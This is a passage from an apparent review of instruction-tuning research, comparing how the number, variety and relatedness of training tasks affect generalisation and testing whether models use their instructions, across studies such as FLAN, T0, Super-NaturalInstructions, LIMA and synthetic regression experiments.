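Results also depend on how similar the added tasks are to the test tasks. In the same project, two tests required reasoning: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Increasing the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,531 did not improve results on these tests, and the ROUGE-L score without examples fell from 4.5 to 2.6. When Iyer and colleagues gave 1% of the training mixture to a few other datasets with written-out reasoning, that score rose from 2.4 to 31.3. Part of the increase reflects a change in style, because ROUGE-L measures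 how closely an answer resembles the reference reasoning.

The effect of model size is less clear. Instruction tuning made FLAN's base models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks, but Webson and colleagues saw gains in a T5 model with only 3 billion. They suggest this is because T5 first learned by filling in missing text, which often prepares a model better for fine-tuning than predicting the next word does, and because their prompts were more varied than FLAN's.

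OPT-IML gives some evidence that the first reason is not the full explanation. OPT, like FLAN's base model, learned only by next-word prediction. Instruction tuning raised its average score on 14 standard datasets, without solved examples, from 54.4 to 56.9 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version and from 59.2 to 66.3 for the 30-billion version. This test is easier than FLAN's because the datasets include question answering, a category that was in training. Still, it shows that a small model of this type can train on some 1,500 tasks without getting worse on average. The larger model gained nearly three times as much, which fits the view that the benefit depends on model size.

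If the amount of training grows with the number of tasks, either could explain the improvement. Iyer and colleagues ruled this out by training every model for 2,000 steps. Scores still rose with the number of tasks, even though the models saw fewer examples of each one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each new task added its own examples, so the amount of training data also grew. But extra examples of existing tasks stopped helping at 64 per task, so the additional data alone is unlikely to explain the improvement they found.

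### Can one well-chosen task do better than hundreds?

If similarity between the training and test tasks matters so much, training on a single suitable task might be enough. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, tested this with T0's own training data. They counted every prompt as a task, so their 296 "tasks" are 36 datasets with about eight wordings each. For each prompt they trained an expert, a copy of the 3-billion-parameter T5 in which they trained only a small added module. They compared these experts with T0-3B, which was trained on the whole mixture.

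Seven of the 296 experts had a higher average score than T0-3B across 11 held-out datasets. The best had trained on a single prompt for Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. It averaged 54.63%, compared with 51.43% for T0-3B. Jang and colleagues conclude that the kind of training task may matter more than the number of tasks.

Their detailed scores suggest that the Cosmos QA expert's lead came from tasks similar to the one it was trained on. It beat T0-3B by between 12 and 17 points on three of the 11 datasets, which ask for the best ending to a story or a sentence. Choosing between endings to an everyday story is close to the Cosmos QA task. On the other eight datasets, the expert was one point behind T0-3B on average. It scored 49.53% on RTE, an entailment test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. T0 was also at a disadvantage on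 HellaSwag, one of the three, because the instructions in its prompts lowered its score. When Webson and colleagues removed them, the 11-billion-parameter version of T0 rose from 33.65% to 57.93%.

The winning expert's lead is also partly due to selection, since Jang and colleagues picked it by its score on the 11 test datasets. The other 289 experts scored below T0-3B, so an expert chosen at random would have done worse than T0-3B 98% of the time. On 13 further tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests, the same expert had a smaller lead, 48.13 to 46.84. It scored higher on six of the 13, one of them by 0.04 points.

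An expert that does well on one kind of test may do poorly on another. The expert trained to summarise dialogues in SAMSum was the best on eight held-out tasks that require the model to write text, averaging 44.81 against 37.98 for T0-3B. But on the 11 datasets above, it was 9.15 points worse than T0-3B.

Someone therefore has to choose the right expert for each new task, which is difficult without labelled examples. Jang and colleagues tried to do this automatically. They stored 100 training examples for every expert, took 32 unlabelled inputs from the new task, found the stored example most similar to each input, and used the expert whose examples were matched most often.

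| Model | 11 datasets with fixed answers | 8 writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, trained on the whole mixture | 51.43 | 37.98 |
| Best single expert for this set of tests | 54.63 | 44.81 |
| Expert chosen automatically for each test | 53.48 | 32.61 |
| Expert with the best score on each test | 63.37 | 51.67 |

Choosing experts automatically worked slightly better than T0-3B on the first set and clearly worse on the second. The bottom row shows the results of a perfect choice, and these are almost certainly too optimistic. One of the 11 datasets, CB, has only 56 test examples. With 296 experts, some will do well on so few examples partly by luck, and selecting the highest scorer favors them.

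Separate experts have a practical advantage, because a developer can add one for a new task without retraining the others. Choosing the right expert has also become easier for tasks that already have one. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) deals with image classifiers merged into one model by combining their parameters. With a standard merging method, accuracy falls from 70.6% for 8 tasks to 46.8% for 50. The paper's method recovers a suitable expert from the merged model without being told the task, and loses very little accuracy at 50 tasks. But a new task has no expert of its own to recover, and instruction tuning is meant to handle new tasks.

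Recent evidence also suggests that most single-task models generalize poorly. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on one task raised scores on that task by 4.0 points on average and lowered scores on the others by 5.1. Reinforcement learning on one task raised scores on the others by 2.3. These averages don't rule out an exceptional task like Cosmos QA. The expert approach may also have looked better in 2023 because the underlying T5 model could do so little from a request alone that it had less ability to lose than a current model.

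### Supervised fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent experiment also shows continued but shrinking gains, although it counts tasks differently. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 workplace assignments, such as comparing suppliers using quotations and demand forecasts. They then fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 4, 27 and 35 billion parameters, on a stronger model's solutions to these assignments. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work, the 35-billion-parameter model rose from 879 to 1,565 Elo, a rating that rises with wins in head-to-head comparisons.

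They also trained on sets of different sizes, up to 110,000 assignments. Larger models gained more from additional assignments, as they had in the OPT-IML comparison, but their returns began to diminish at smaller amounts of data. This is a reason to choose the size of the training set to suit the model rather than always use every available task.

A WorkFactory task is one assignment with its own files, so it is closer to a single training example than to a Super-NaturalInstructions task, which has thousands of instances. The assignments average 184 for each of 612 occupations, which means much of the growth in the number of tasks is more work of familiar kinds. GDPval-AA likewise tests new assignments in occupations that the training data probably covers. The result supports the older finding about new tasks in familiar categories but is weak evidence about new categories.

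Using a stronger teacher model to write solutions to the same assignments also added 235 Elo, which on the usual scale means winning about four comparisons out of five. Better planning and repair of the assignments, which fixed missing or contradictory information, added 81 Elo.

Other recent work places less emphasis on quantity. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) cites repeated findings that enlarging an instruction set alone doesn't guarantee improvement. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varied prompts and worked reasoning are enough for strong generalisation, often without changing the training algorithm. It varied the prompts and the form of the answers, so it doesn't show the effect of adding more tasks. The thesis *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a field divided between large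 task collections and small, carefully chosen datasets.

A robotics experiment in the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a cleaner count of tasks, but it tests tasks the model trained on rather than new ones. The model trained on 5, 10 and then 19 physical tasks, with six passes through the data each time. Average progress on the first five tasks, which were in training throughout, rose from 73.96% to 83.75%. This shows that adding tasks helped existing ones, though the total amount of training also grew.

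None of these studies repeats the older design on a current language model, using a known number of distinct tasks and holding out whole categories from training. This is now hard to do because a current model has probably already been trained on most standard language tasks before fine-tuning begins. It is therefore unknown whether another thousand kinds of task would still help such a model.

Extra tasks may do harm. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests whether models trained from scratch in a controlled setting can use new entities in some tasks after fine-tuning introduces them through others. Some models fine-tuned on several tasks did worse than models fine-tuned on the best of those tasks alone. The damage came from tasks that lead a network to represent the same world differently when it is trained on them separately. Gradient descent on such a task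 may store information about a new entity where the model can't use it for the other tasks.

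## Variety of tasks compared with amount of data

Adding tasks to a training mixture usually also changes the amount of data, the number of examples per task and the chance that some training task resembles the test. To separate these effects, several groups have fixed the amount of data and varied only the tasks. Many of them train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, because a program can generate as many as the experiment needs.

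Task count, variety and relatedness are separate properties of a mixture. Variety is how much the tasks differ from one another, and relatedness is how close they are to the test task. A mixture of 500 sentiment tasks has a high count but little variety, and it is closely related to a test on hotel reviews but not to one on translation. The phrase "task diversity" can blur these differences. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term for the number of tasks of one kind and others for the number of kinds.

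### Following unseen rewriting rules

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) reduces instruction following to finding and replacing text. Each instruction is a rule $x \to y$, where $x$ and $y$ are strings of letters, and the model must replace the leftmost $x$ in the input with $y$. *Only-IF* (2024), a longer paper by the same researchers, gives the example iss → art. This rule turns "mississippi" into "martissippi" but leaves "canada", which doesn't contain "iss", unchanged.

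They trained small networks from scratch on a fixed budget of one million examples. With $I$ rules and $S$ examples of each,

$$I \times S = 1{,}000{,}000,$$

so every additional rule leaves fewer examples for the others. They then tested each network on 100,000 examples with rules that it had never seen.

Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to follow new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Networks trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. The total amount of data was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

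The examples don't have to be spread evenly across rules if there are enough rules. When Zhang and colleagues gave a few rules most of the examples, networks trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules lost little accuracy. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the imbalance was large, because many rules then hardly appeared and the effective number of rules dropped below the threshold.

Training on many rules did not teach networks to follow different kinds of rules if the training rules were too similar. In one experiment, the strings in the rules had to follow a pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated block (abcabc) or a mirrored block (abccba). Networks trained on one pattern could follow new rules with the same pattern but scored zero on less restricted ones. Mixing repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Networks trained on all three patterns learned to follow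 less restricted rules, provided they had seen more than 500 rules.

Varied inputs could partly make up for having fewer rules. Zhang and colleagues tested networks on inputs that contained the string to replace between 1 and 20 times. A network trained on 1,000 rules, with the string always appearing once, scored 41%, while one trained on 500 rules, with the string appearing between 1 and 20 times, scored 62%. With 200 rules, every network scored zero, however varied its inputs were.

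Llama-2, a pre-trained language model with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned. It could already replace words, so it was given a harder task. It had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on few instructions, it succeeded only when the word was absent and the sentence needed no change. At 9,000 instructions, evenly removing half of the examples did not hurt its performance.

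These thresholds don't show how many language tasks a model needs. All the rules describe the same operation, and the whole experiment might count as a single task in a benchmark like Super-NaturalInstructions. The 400 rules were enough for a small network to learn to read a rule from its input and apply it, which is a much narrower skill than carrying out any written request.

### Adding data from other domains

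In *Only-IF*, Zhang and colleagues moved on to algebra and then to practical fine-tuning. For algebra, they trained Mistral-7B, a pre-trained model, to apply a given rule, such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, to the matching part of an expression. The training set always had 50,000 examples, so covering more rules meant fewer examples of each. Even so, the more rules the training set covered, the better the model applied unseen ones.

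For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter code model, and averaged its scores on four programming benchmarks. Training on 20,000 coding examples gave 64.2. Replacing 2,000 of them with general instructions raised the score to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 from training on 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 gave only 64.5. A little variety therefore helped about as much as nearly four times the data, but adding more left too few coding examples.

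The experiments with general-purpose models fine-tuned Mistral-7B on different combinations of UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic problems, and OpenOrca, which covers a wider range of instructions. The resulting models were tested on reasoning, knowledge, programming and constraint following (IFEval).

| Training examples | Average on all tests | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
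|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 46.1 | 40.8 | 51.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. Averaged over all tests, 20,000 mixed examples beat 80,000 from UltraInteract alone, but when IFEval is excluded, the larger and narrower dataset is ahead, 51.6 to 49.0. OpenOrca's general instructions are also closer to what IFEval tests than UltraInteract's problems are, so the improvement may come as much from the training data's similarity to the test as from its variety.

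*LIMA* (2023) reports a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with varied questions, gave significantly better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where the prompts are similar. The paper acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways. It is hard to change the variety of real text without also changing its subject or style.

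### When a model acts as if only its training tasks exist

A network trained on a few tasks might do well by identifying which of them it has been given, without learning how to do a new one. Researchers can test this directly with artificial regression tasks, because there is a formula for the best answer under each approach.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the input with no change to the model's weights. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The input has up to 16 examples, each a list $x$ and an answer

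$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise},$$

where $w \cdot x$ multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The network must predict the answer for a new $x$. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random, trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on these alone, and tested it on newly drawn ones.

If only the $M$ training tasks existed, the best method would be to average them, giving most weight to those that fit the examples:

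$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $w$ could be any list drawn from the same distribution, the best method would be ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ holds the example inputs, $y$ their answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

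In a one-number version, suppose the training tasks are "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 3", and the input contains four examples in which 1 becomes 5. The averaging method estimates a multiplier of 3, the closest one in the training tasks. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates $20/4.25 \approx 4.7$, and more examples bring its estimate closer to 5.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the averaging method, doing very well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its answers moved towards ridge regression, and with enough tasks it solved new ones about as well as ridge regression. The total amount of training data was the same for every number of tasks.

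Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of data separately, giving the network two or four times as many examples of each task. With roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra data moved the network's answers on new tasks further from ridge regression. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it moved those answers closer. More data on the same tasks can therefore help or hurt performance on new ones, depending on how many tasks there are.

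This is surprising because the averaging method always gives the lowest possible training loss, yet above the threshold the network learns a more general method. Raventós and colleagues suspect that some feature of the training process favours the general method. In support, they found that weight decay, which discourages large parameters, lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse.

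The threshold varies. A smaller network reached it at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so a network with more capacity may need more tasks before it stops relying on the ones it has seen. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the length of $w$ doubled, from 8 to 16 and then 32. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a related estimate for networks trained on sequences from different chains, each with its own pattern. Its network could memorise only some of the chains when there were more than about 256, and extrapolation suggests it would memorise none if there were more than about 5,000.

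### How different the tasks must be

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same distribution, so using more tasks also covered the possible tasks more evenly. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how far apart the tasks were. They again trained transformers from scratch on regression, but represented each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole, while test tasks could come from anywhere on the sphere.

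In the main experiment, every training input came with a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. Even so, networks trained on tasks from a cap reaching less than about 120° from the pole did well only on tasks in or near that cap. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite the pole. Adding noise to the answers raised this threshold to about 135°.

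In ten dimensions, a cap reaching 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so by then the networks had seen most of the possible tasks and had to extend what they learned to only the remaining 6%. But coverage alone doesn't explain the result, because the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers also changed at about 120°.

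Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of cap size and number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap solved new tasks from inside the cap but not from the far side of the sphere. Solving both required enough tasks and a large enough cap. When the input contained few examples, though, networks trained on a narrow range of tasks were more accurate within that range than ordinary least squares, a general method.

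Adding training tasks can make results worse if they are too unlike the test tasks. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the error of a simplified regression model whose training tasks varied a great deal in some directions and little in others. Adding training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks varied in the same way, but could increase it when the test tasks varied mainly in directions where the training tasks hardly did. Their measure of how well the training and test tasks matched also predicted the error of ordinary transformers.

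### A related task, and less practice on each

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic tasks that people would recognise as different, such as multiplying two numbers or adding up a number's digits. They trained transformers from scratch on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks from IntWorld, their collection of integer tasks, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. They then fine-tuned each network on 20 examples of a task that was not in the original training, predecessor, which means subtracting one from a number.

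Every network had 20,000 training steps, with 64 examples per step, except for one with twice as many. The table shows how often each network gave exactly the right answer after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Original training | Training steps | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 20,000 | 72.2% |
| The same 8 tasks without successor | 20,000 | 16.6% |
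| 16 tasks, including successor | 20,000 | 21.0% |
| 16 tasks, including successor | 40,000 | 36.1% |

Most of the large improvement from 4 to 8 tasks depended on a single closely related task, successor (adding one), which was introduced in the set of 8. Without it, accuracy was only 16.6%. Lack of practice on the other seven tasks is an unlikely reason for the fall, because removing successor left more training for them. The remaining 16.6% might reflect some benefit from the other new tasks, but the three runs varied too much to be sure, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points.

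With 16 tasks, accuracy fell to 21.0%, even though the set still included successor and also included subtraction, of which predecessor is a special case. The number of training steps was fixed, so each task's share fell from about 160,000 examples to 80,000. Results on the training tasks suggest that this was too few for some of them, since accuracy on addition dropped from 86% with 8 tasks to 35% with 16.

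Doubling the training steps restored the amount of practice per task and raised accuracy on predecessor to 36.1%. This is evidence that reduced practice caused part of the drop, but it accounts for only about 15 of the 51 points lost. The rest may come from interference or from a small network dividing its capacity among more tasks, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. With 100 examples of predecessor instead of 20, the gap narrowed, with accuracy at 98% for 8 tasks and 83% for 16.

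Having a related task in the mixture didn't always help. After the network had trained on 8 tasks and 20 examples of the new one, its accuracy was 8.2% on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division), 0.9% on finding the least common multiple, and zero on sorting a list. Sorting depends on comparing numbers, which the network had already learned well, but it takes several more steps, whereas predecessor differs from successor only in direction.

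The networks trained on more tasks seemed to hold more information relevant to new tasks. Meng and colleagues froze each network and fitted a simple linear formula to its internal values to predict the answers to held-out tasks. The average fit rose from 0.20 after training on 1 task to 0.37 after 16, where 1 is a perfect fit. The network trained on 16 tasks had more usable information by this measure, even though it learned the predecessor task less well than the one trained on 8.

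The tasks in a second collection, PermWorld, are to compute properties of permutations, or orderings of a list. For example, the ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents, which are places where the next number is smaller. After 20 examples of each new property, networks that had first trained on 1 property reached 16.6% accuracy, and those that had first trained on 16 reached 33.6%. A network with no earlier training reached 34.3%, but it learned with larger steps. In a separate comparison at the same step size, the networks trained on 16 properties were ahead by 3 to 12 points. The results therefore support some benefit from earlier training, but the size of that benefit depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings.

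### The same question with language tasks

Chan, Pieler and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*, tested a much larger range of tasks on a pre-trained language model. They converted tables from websites into 413,299 tasks in which the model fills in a missing entry in a row, given other rows as solved examples. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on different selections of these tasks and tested it on 52 language tasks. Training on more than 40 tasks did not improve scores, and scores fell beyond 5,000 tasks. Using at most one task from each website made the selection more varied but had little effect on scores.

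Chan and colleagues' best narrow dataset came from Google's product support pages. It improved the average test score by 7.5%, compared with 6.7% for 40 language datasets prepared by researchers. The site was the best of 20, so its small lead may be partly luck. But the test had no tasks about software, and several other unrelated websites also helped. Chan and colleagues suggest that their model was learning how to use solved examples in general, a skill it could learn from almost any table. GPT-2 had also been trained on a lot of varied text before fine-tuning, which might explain why it needed fewer tasks than networks trained from scratch.

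Deb, Zheng and Awadallah (2022), in *Boosting Natural Language Generation from Instructions with Meta-Learning*, fine-tuned BART on each of two mixtures from Super-NaturalInstructions. One had 306 tasks that all required writing text, and the other had 916 tasks, which included classification and other kinds. They tested only on writing tasks, which the smaller mixture matched more closely.

One test set contained 33 summarising and title-writing tasks, which were absent from both mixtures. The other contained 81 writing tasks chosen at random, many of them similar to training tasks. The table shows ROUGE-2 scores, which are based on matching pairs of neighbouring words.

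| Test tasks | What the input contained | 306 writing tasks | 916 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and titles | One solved example | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Summaries and titles | Full description and one example | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Random writing tasks | One solved example | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Random writing tasks | Full description and one example | 12.0 | 11.6 |

The larger mixture did slightly better on kinds of task that neither mixture had covered. The two did about equally well on the random writing tasks, so the smaller mixture's similarity to the test roughly made up for having a third as many tasks.

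The larger mixture also had more data, about 120,000 examples against 52,000. Deb and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar amounts of data and report similar results, but they give no figures. The extra data plausibly mattered little, since Wang and colleagues had found no gain on new tasks beyond about 64 examples per task. But the larger mixture's advantage was only about one point, so without figures it is hard to know how much of it remained when the amounts were similar.

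The larger mixture did much worse when the input contained only a short description of the task, with no solved example. It scored 2.0 on summaries and titles, compared with 10.1 for the smaller mixture. Deb and colleagues suggest that short descriptions become ambiguous in a large mixture because several tasks may share the same description.

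## What models take from the instructions

A model can score well on a held-out task without using most of the information in its instructions. Suppose a new task is to say whether a customer's complaint concerns "price" or "delivery". A model without instruction tuning might continue the complaint and score zero. A tuned model that has learned only to pick one of the two words, ignoring the rest of the instruction, will be right about half the time.

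Under this rival explanation, tuning teaches the model the form of an answer and which answers are allowed. The model may then guess among those answers, or it may already have been able to do the task after pre-training and only needed to learn how to respond. Researchers have tested both possibilities by damaging or removing the instructions and measuring how much the scores fall.

### Instructions without their meaning

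In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 held-out ones. For most classification tasks, they reduced the task definition to a list of the possible answers, such as "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require free text, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested with these simplified definitions scored almost the same as models with the full ones, whether they trained on 10 or 800 examples per task.

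In another experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training instruction with a wrong one in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng also compared tuned models with a baseline that guesses at random among the allowed answers. On the classification tasks, the baseline gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time. If a model only guesses, and a share $f$ of its answers are allowed ones, its accuracy should be about

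$$f \times 42.6\%.$$

The untuned T5 gave an allowed answer 27% of the time. If those answers were guesses, its accuracy would be 11.5%, and it was actually 12.8%. After training on a single example of each task, it gave an allowed answer 97% of the time. Guessing would then give an accuracy of 41.3%, and it scored 43%. Guessing in the right format can therefore account for nearly the whole gain of 30 points.

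Format alone can't explain the result with more data. At 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, about nine points above the guessing baseline. The model matched that baseline only when it had seen fewer than about five examples of each task, far below the 64 or so at which Wang and colleagues found that scores on new tasks stop improving. A very small training set therefore makes format seem more important than it is.

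Kung and Peng's experiments with altered instructions are also limited, because a model could have worked out the task from whichever part of the input was intact. When they simplified the definitions, the input still contained two correct solved examples, and when they trained with wrong examples, it still contained the full definition. Wrong examples at test time did lower the scores, especially on word analogies, so the tuned models were using the examples they received.

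A model can also score below its ability because it answers in the wrong format. T0 gave an allowed answer on only 65% of the classification tests and scored 34.0%, worse than guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed answers, it scored 51.3%. This helps explain why T0 did badly on Super-NaturalInstructions, and means some of Tk-Instruct's lead over T0 came from answering in the right format.

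### Definitions and examples are not interchangeable

Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, each on a different kind of instruction, and tested each version on every kind. The scores are ROUGE-L on the 119 held-out English tasks.

| Instructions in training | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
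| Dataset name and task category | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

When trained and tested with the same kind of instructions, the model scored 45.0 with a definition alone, 49.3 with two examples, and 54.3 with both. A definition therefore adds five points even when the model already has two solved examples. This is more than Kung and Peng found, but their model had about a quarter as many parameters.

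Models trained on one kind of instruction did badly on the other. The model trained on definitions scored 36.4 when it received only examples, 13 points below the model trained on examples. The gap was larger for the model trained on examples, which scored 22.4 when it received only definitions, about half the score of the model trained on definitions.

These failures count against the simplest version of the format explanation. All the models were trained on the same outputs, so a general habit of giving short, well-formed answers should have carried over from one kind of instruction to the other. The failures are consistent with a narrower version, in which the model may learn where to find the allowed answers, either in the wording of a definition or in the outputs of the examples. A model trained on only one of these would not have learned to use the other.

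The failures also count somewhat against the view that tuning teaches a general ability to work out what a task is, since such an ability should work from either definitions or examples. But a model trained on both kinds of instruction largely avoided the problem. It scored 42.1 with definitions alone and 49.0 with examples alone, close to the scores of the models trained on only one kind. What tuning teaches seems to depend on the kinds of instruction in the training data.

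*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted the internal signals that carry a task when a model is given written instructions and when it is given solved examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of signal came from different but partly overlapping sets of components.

### Which words matter

Removing words from a definition can show that a model doesn't need them, but not whether it uses them when they are present. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) labelled the parts of every English definition in Super-NaturalInstructions by type, such as a description of the input or a list of labels. They then retrained models with one type removed throughout. The table shows ROUGE-L on a set of tasks they held out for this experiment. Every input also included two solved examples.

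| Definition in training and testing | BART-Large, 0.4 billion | T5-Large, 0.8 billion | T5-XL, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Full, with the words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Full, without information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Category, domain, type of reasoning and label list | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

A full definition raised T5-Large's score by 4.0 points and T5-XL's by 9.4. Shuffling the words removed about half of T5-XL's gain, so the larger model used word order as well as vocabulary. Size isn't the only influence, though. When Kung and Peng trained LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters, on simplified definitions, it lost only 2.6 points on classification and 3.1 on writing tasks.

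Information about labels mattered most, as the format explanation predicts. Yin and colleagues tested the list of labels separately from the explanation of what each label means. But for tasks whose labels had already appeared in training, removing the list made no difference, while removing the explanations lowered performance by 13.2 points. A model that used only the set of allowed answers would not have done worse without the explanations, because it still had the list. The explanations probably matter because the same label, such as "yes", means different things in different tasks. For tasks with new labels, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points, compared with 6.1 for removing the explanations.

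Much of the remaining text was unnecessary. Removing every description of the input lowered T5-XL's score by two points and slightly raised T5-Large's. The short summary in the fourth row did nearly as well as a full definition, but it still conveys more than format, since a category such as "textual entailment" identifies the task. The result shows that a model needs only a few meaningful words.

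### Good answers to the wrong question

Another test is to give a model misleading instructions, which should lead to wrong answers if the model follows them. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompts for entailment. Some contained the right question, some an unrelated question, and some an irrelevant remark. They tested the prompts on several models, including versions of T0, which had not been trained on entailment data.

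One misleading prompt was a question about whether the text was grammatically correct. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, scored 78% on entailment with this prompt, the same as with a proper question. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. When a remark about Middle English replaced the question, T0++ still scored 72%.

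These scores show that the model was not following the prompt, but they are much too high to come from guessing. T0++ could judge entailment, and the pair of sentences seems to have been enough to trigger that ability. Prompts with no added text gave much worse results, so the models did not ignore the wording entirely.

Sensitivity to the wording grew with model size and with the number of training datasets. Without any solved examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about equally well with proper and misleading prompts. The 11-billion version did worse with unrelated questions but not with mildly misleading ones, such as asking whether one sentence paraphrases the other. T0++, which is the same size but was trained on more datasets, did significantly worse with every kind of bad prompt. This suggests that a larger task mixture can make a model more sensitive to instructions, though three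 models are weak evidence.

The choice of answer words had a larger effect than the question. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, on 32 entailment examples with a proper question. Its median accuracy was 22 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped, so that "no" meant entailment. T0 often learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog".

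### Following instructions after almost no training on them

*LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which style of response to use. If so, a small amount of tuning might be enough to make a model respond properly. *LIMA* tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Of these, 750 came from online forums and how-to articles, 200 were written for the paper, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 tasks.

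Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. It gave acceptable answers to 16 of 20 requests unlike anything in its training data.

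*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, so the data contained nothing about which response belongs to which request. It also trained Llama-2-7B on single narrow tasks. A language model judged the results against those of a Llama-2-7B with ordinary instruction tuning, and a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

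| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against ordinary instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on responses without instructions | 43.3% |
| Training on school mathematics problems only | 23.7% |
| Training on poems only | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs only | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes only | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1% |
| No training, three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

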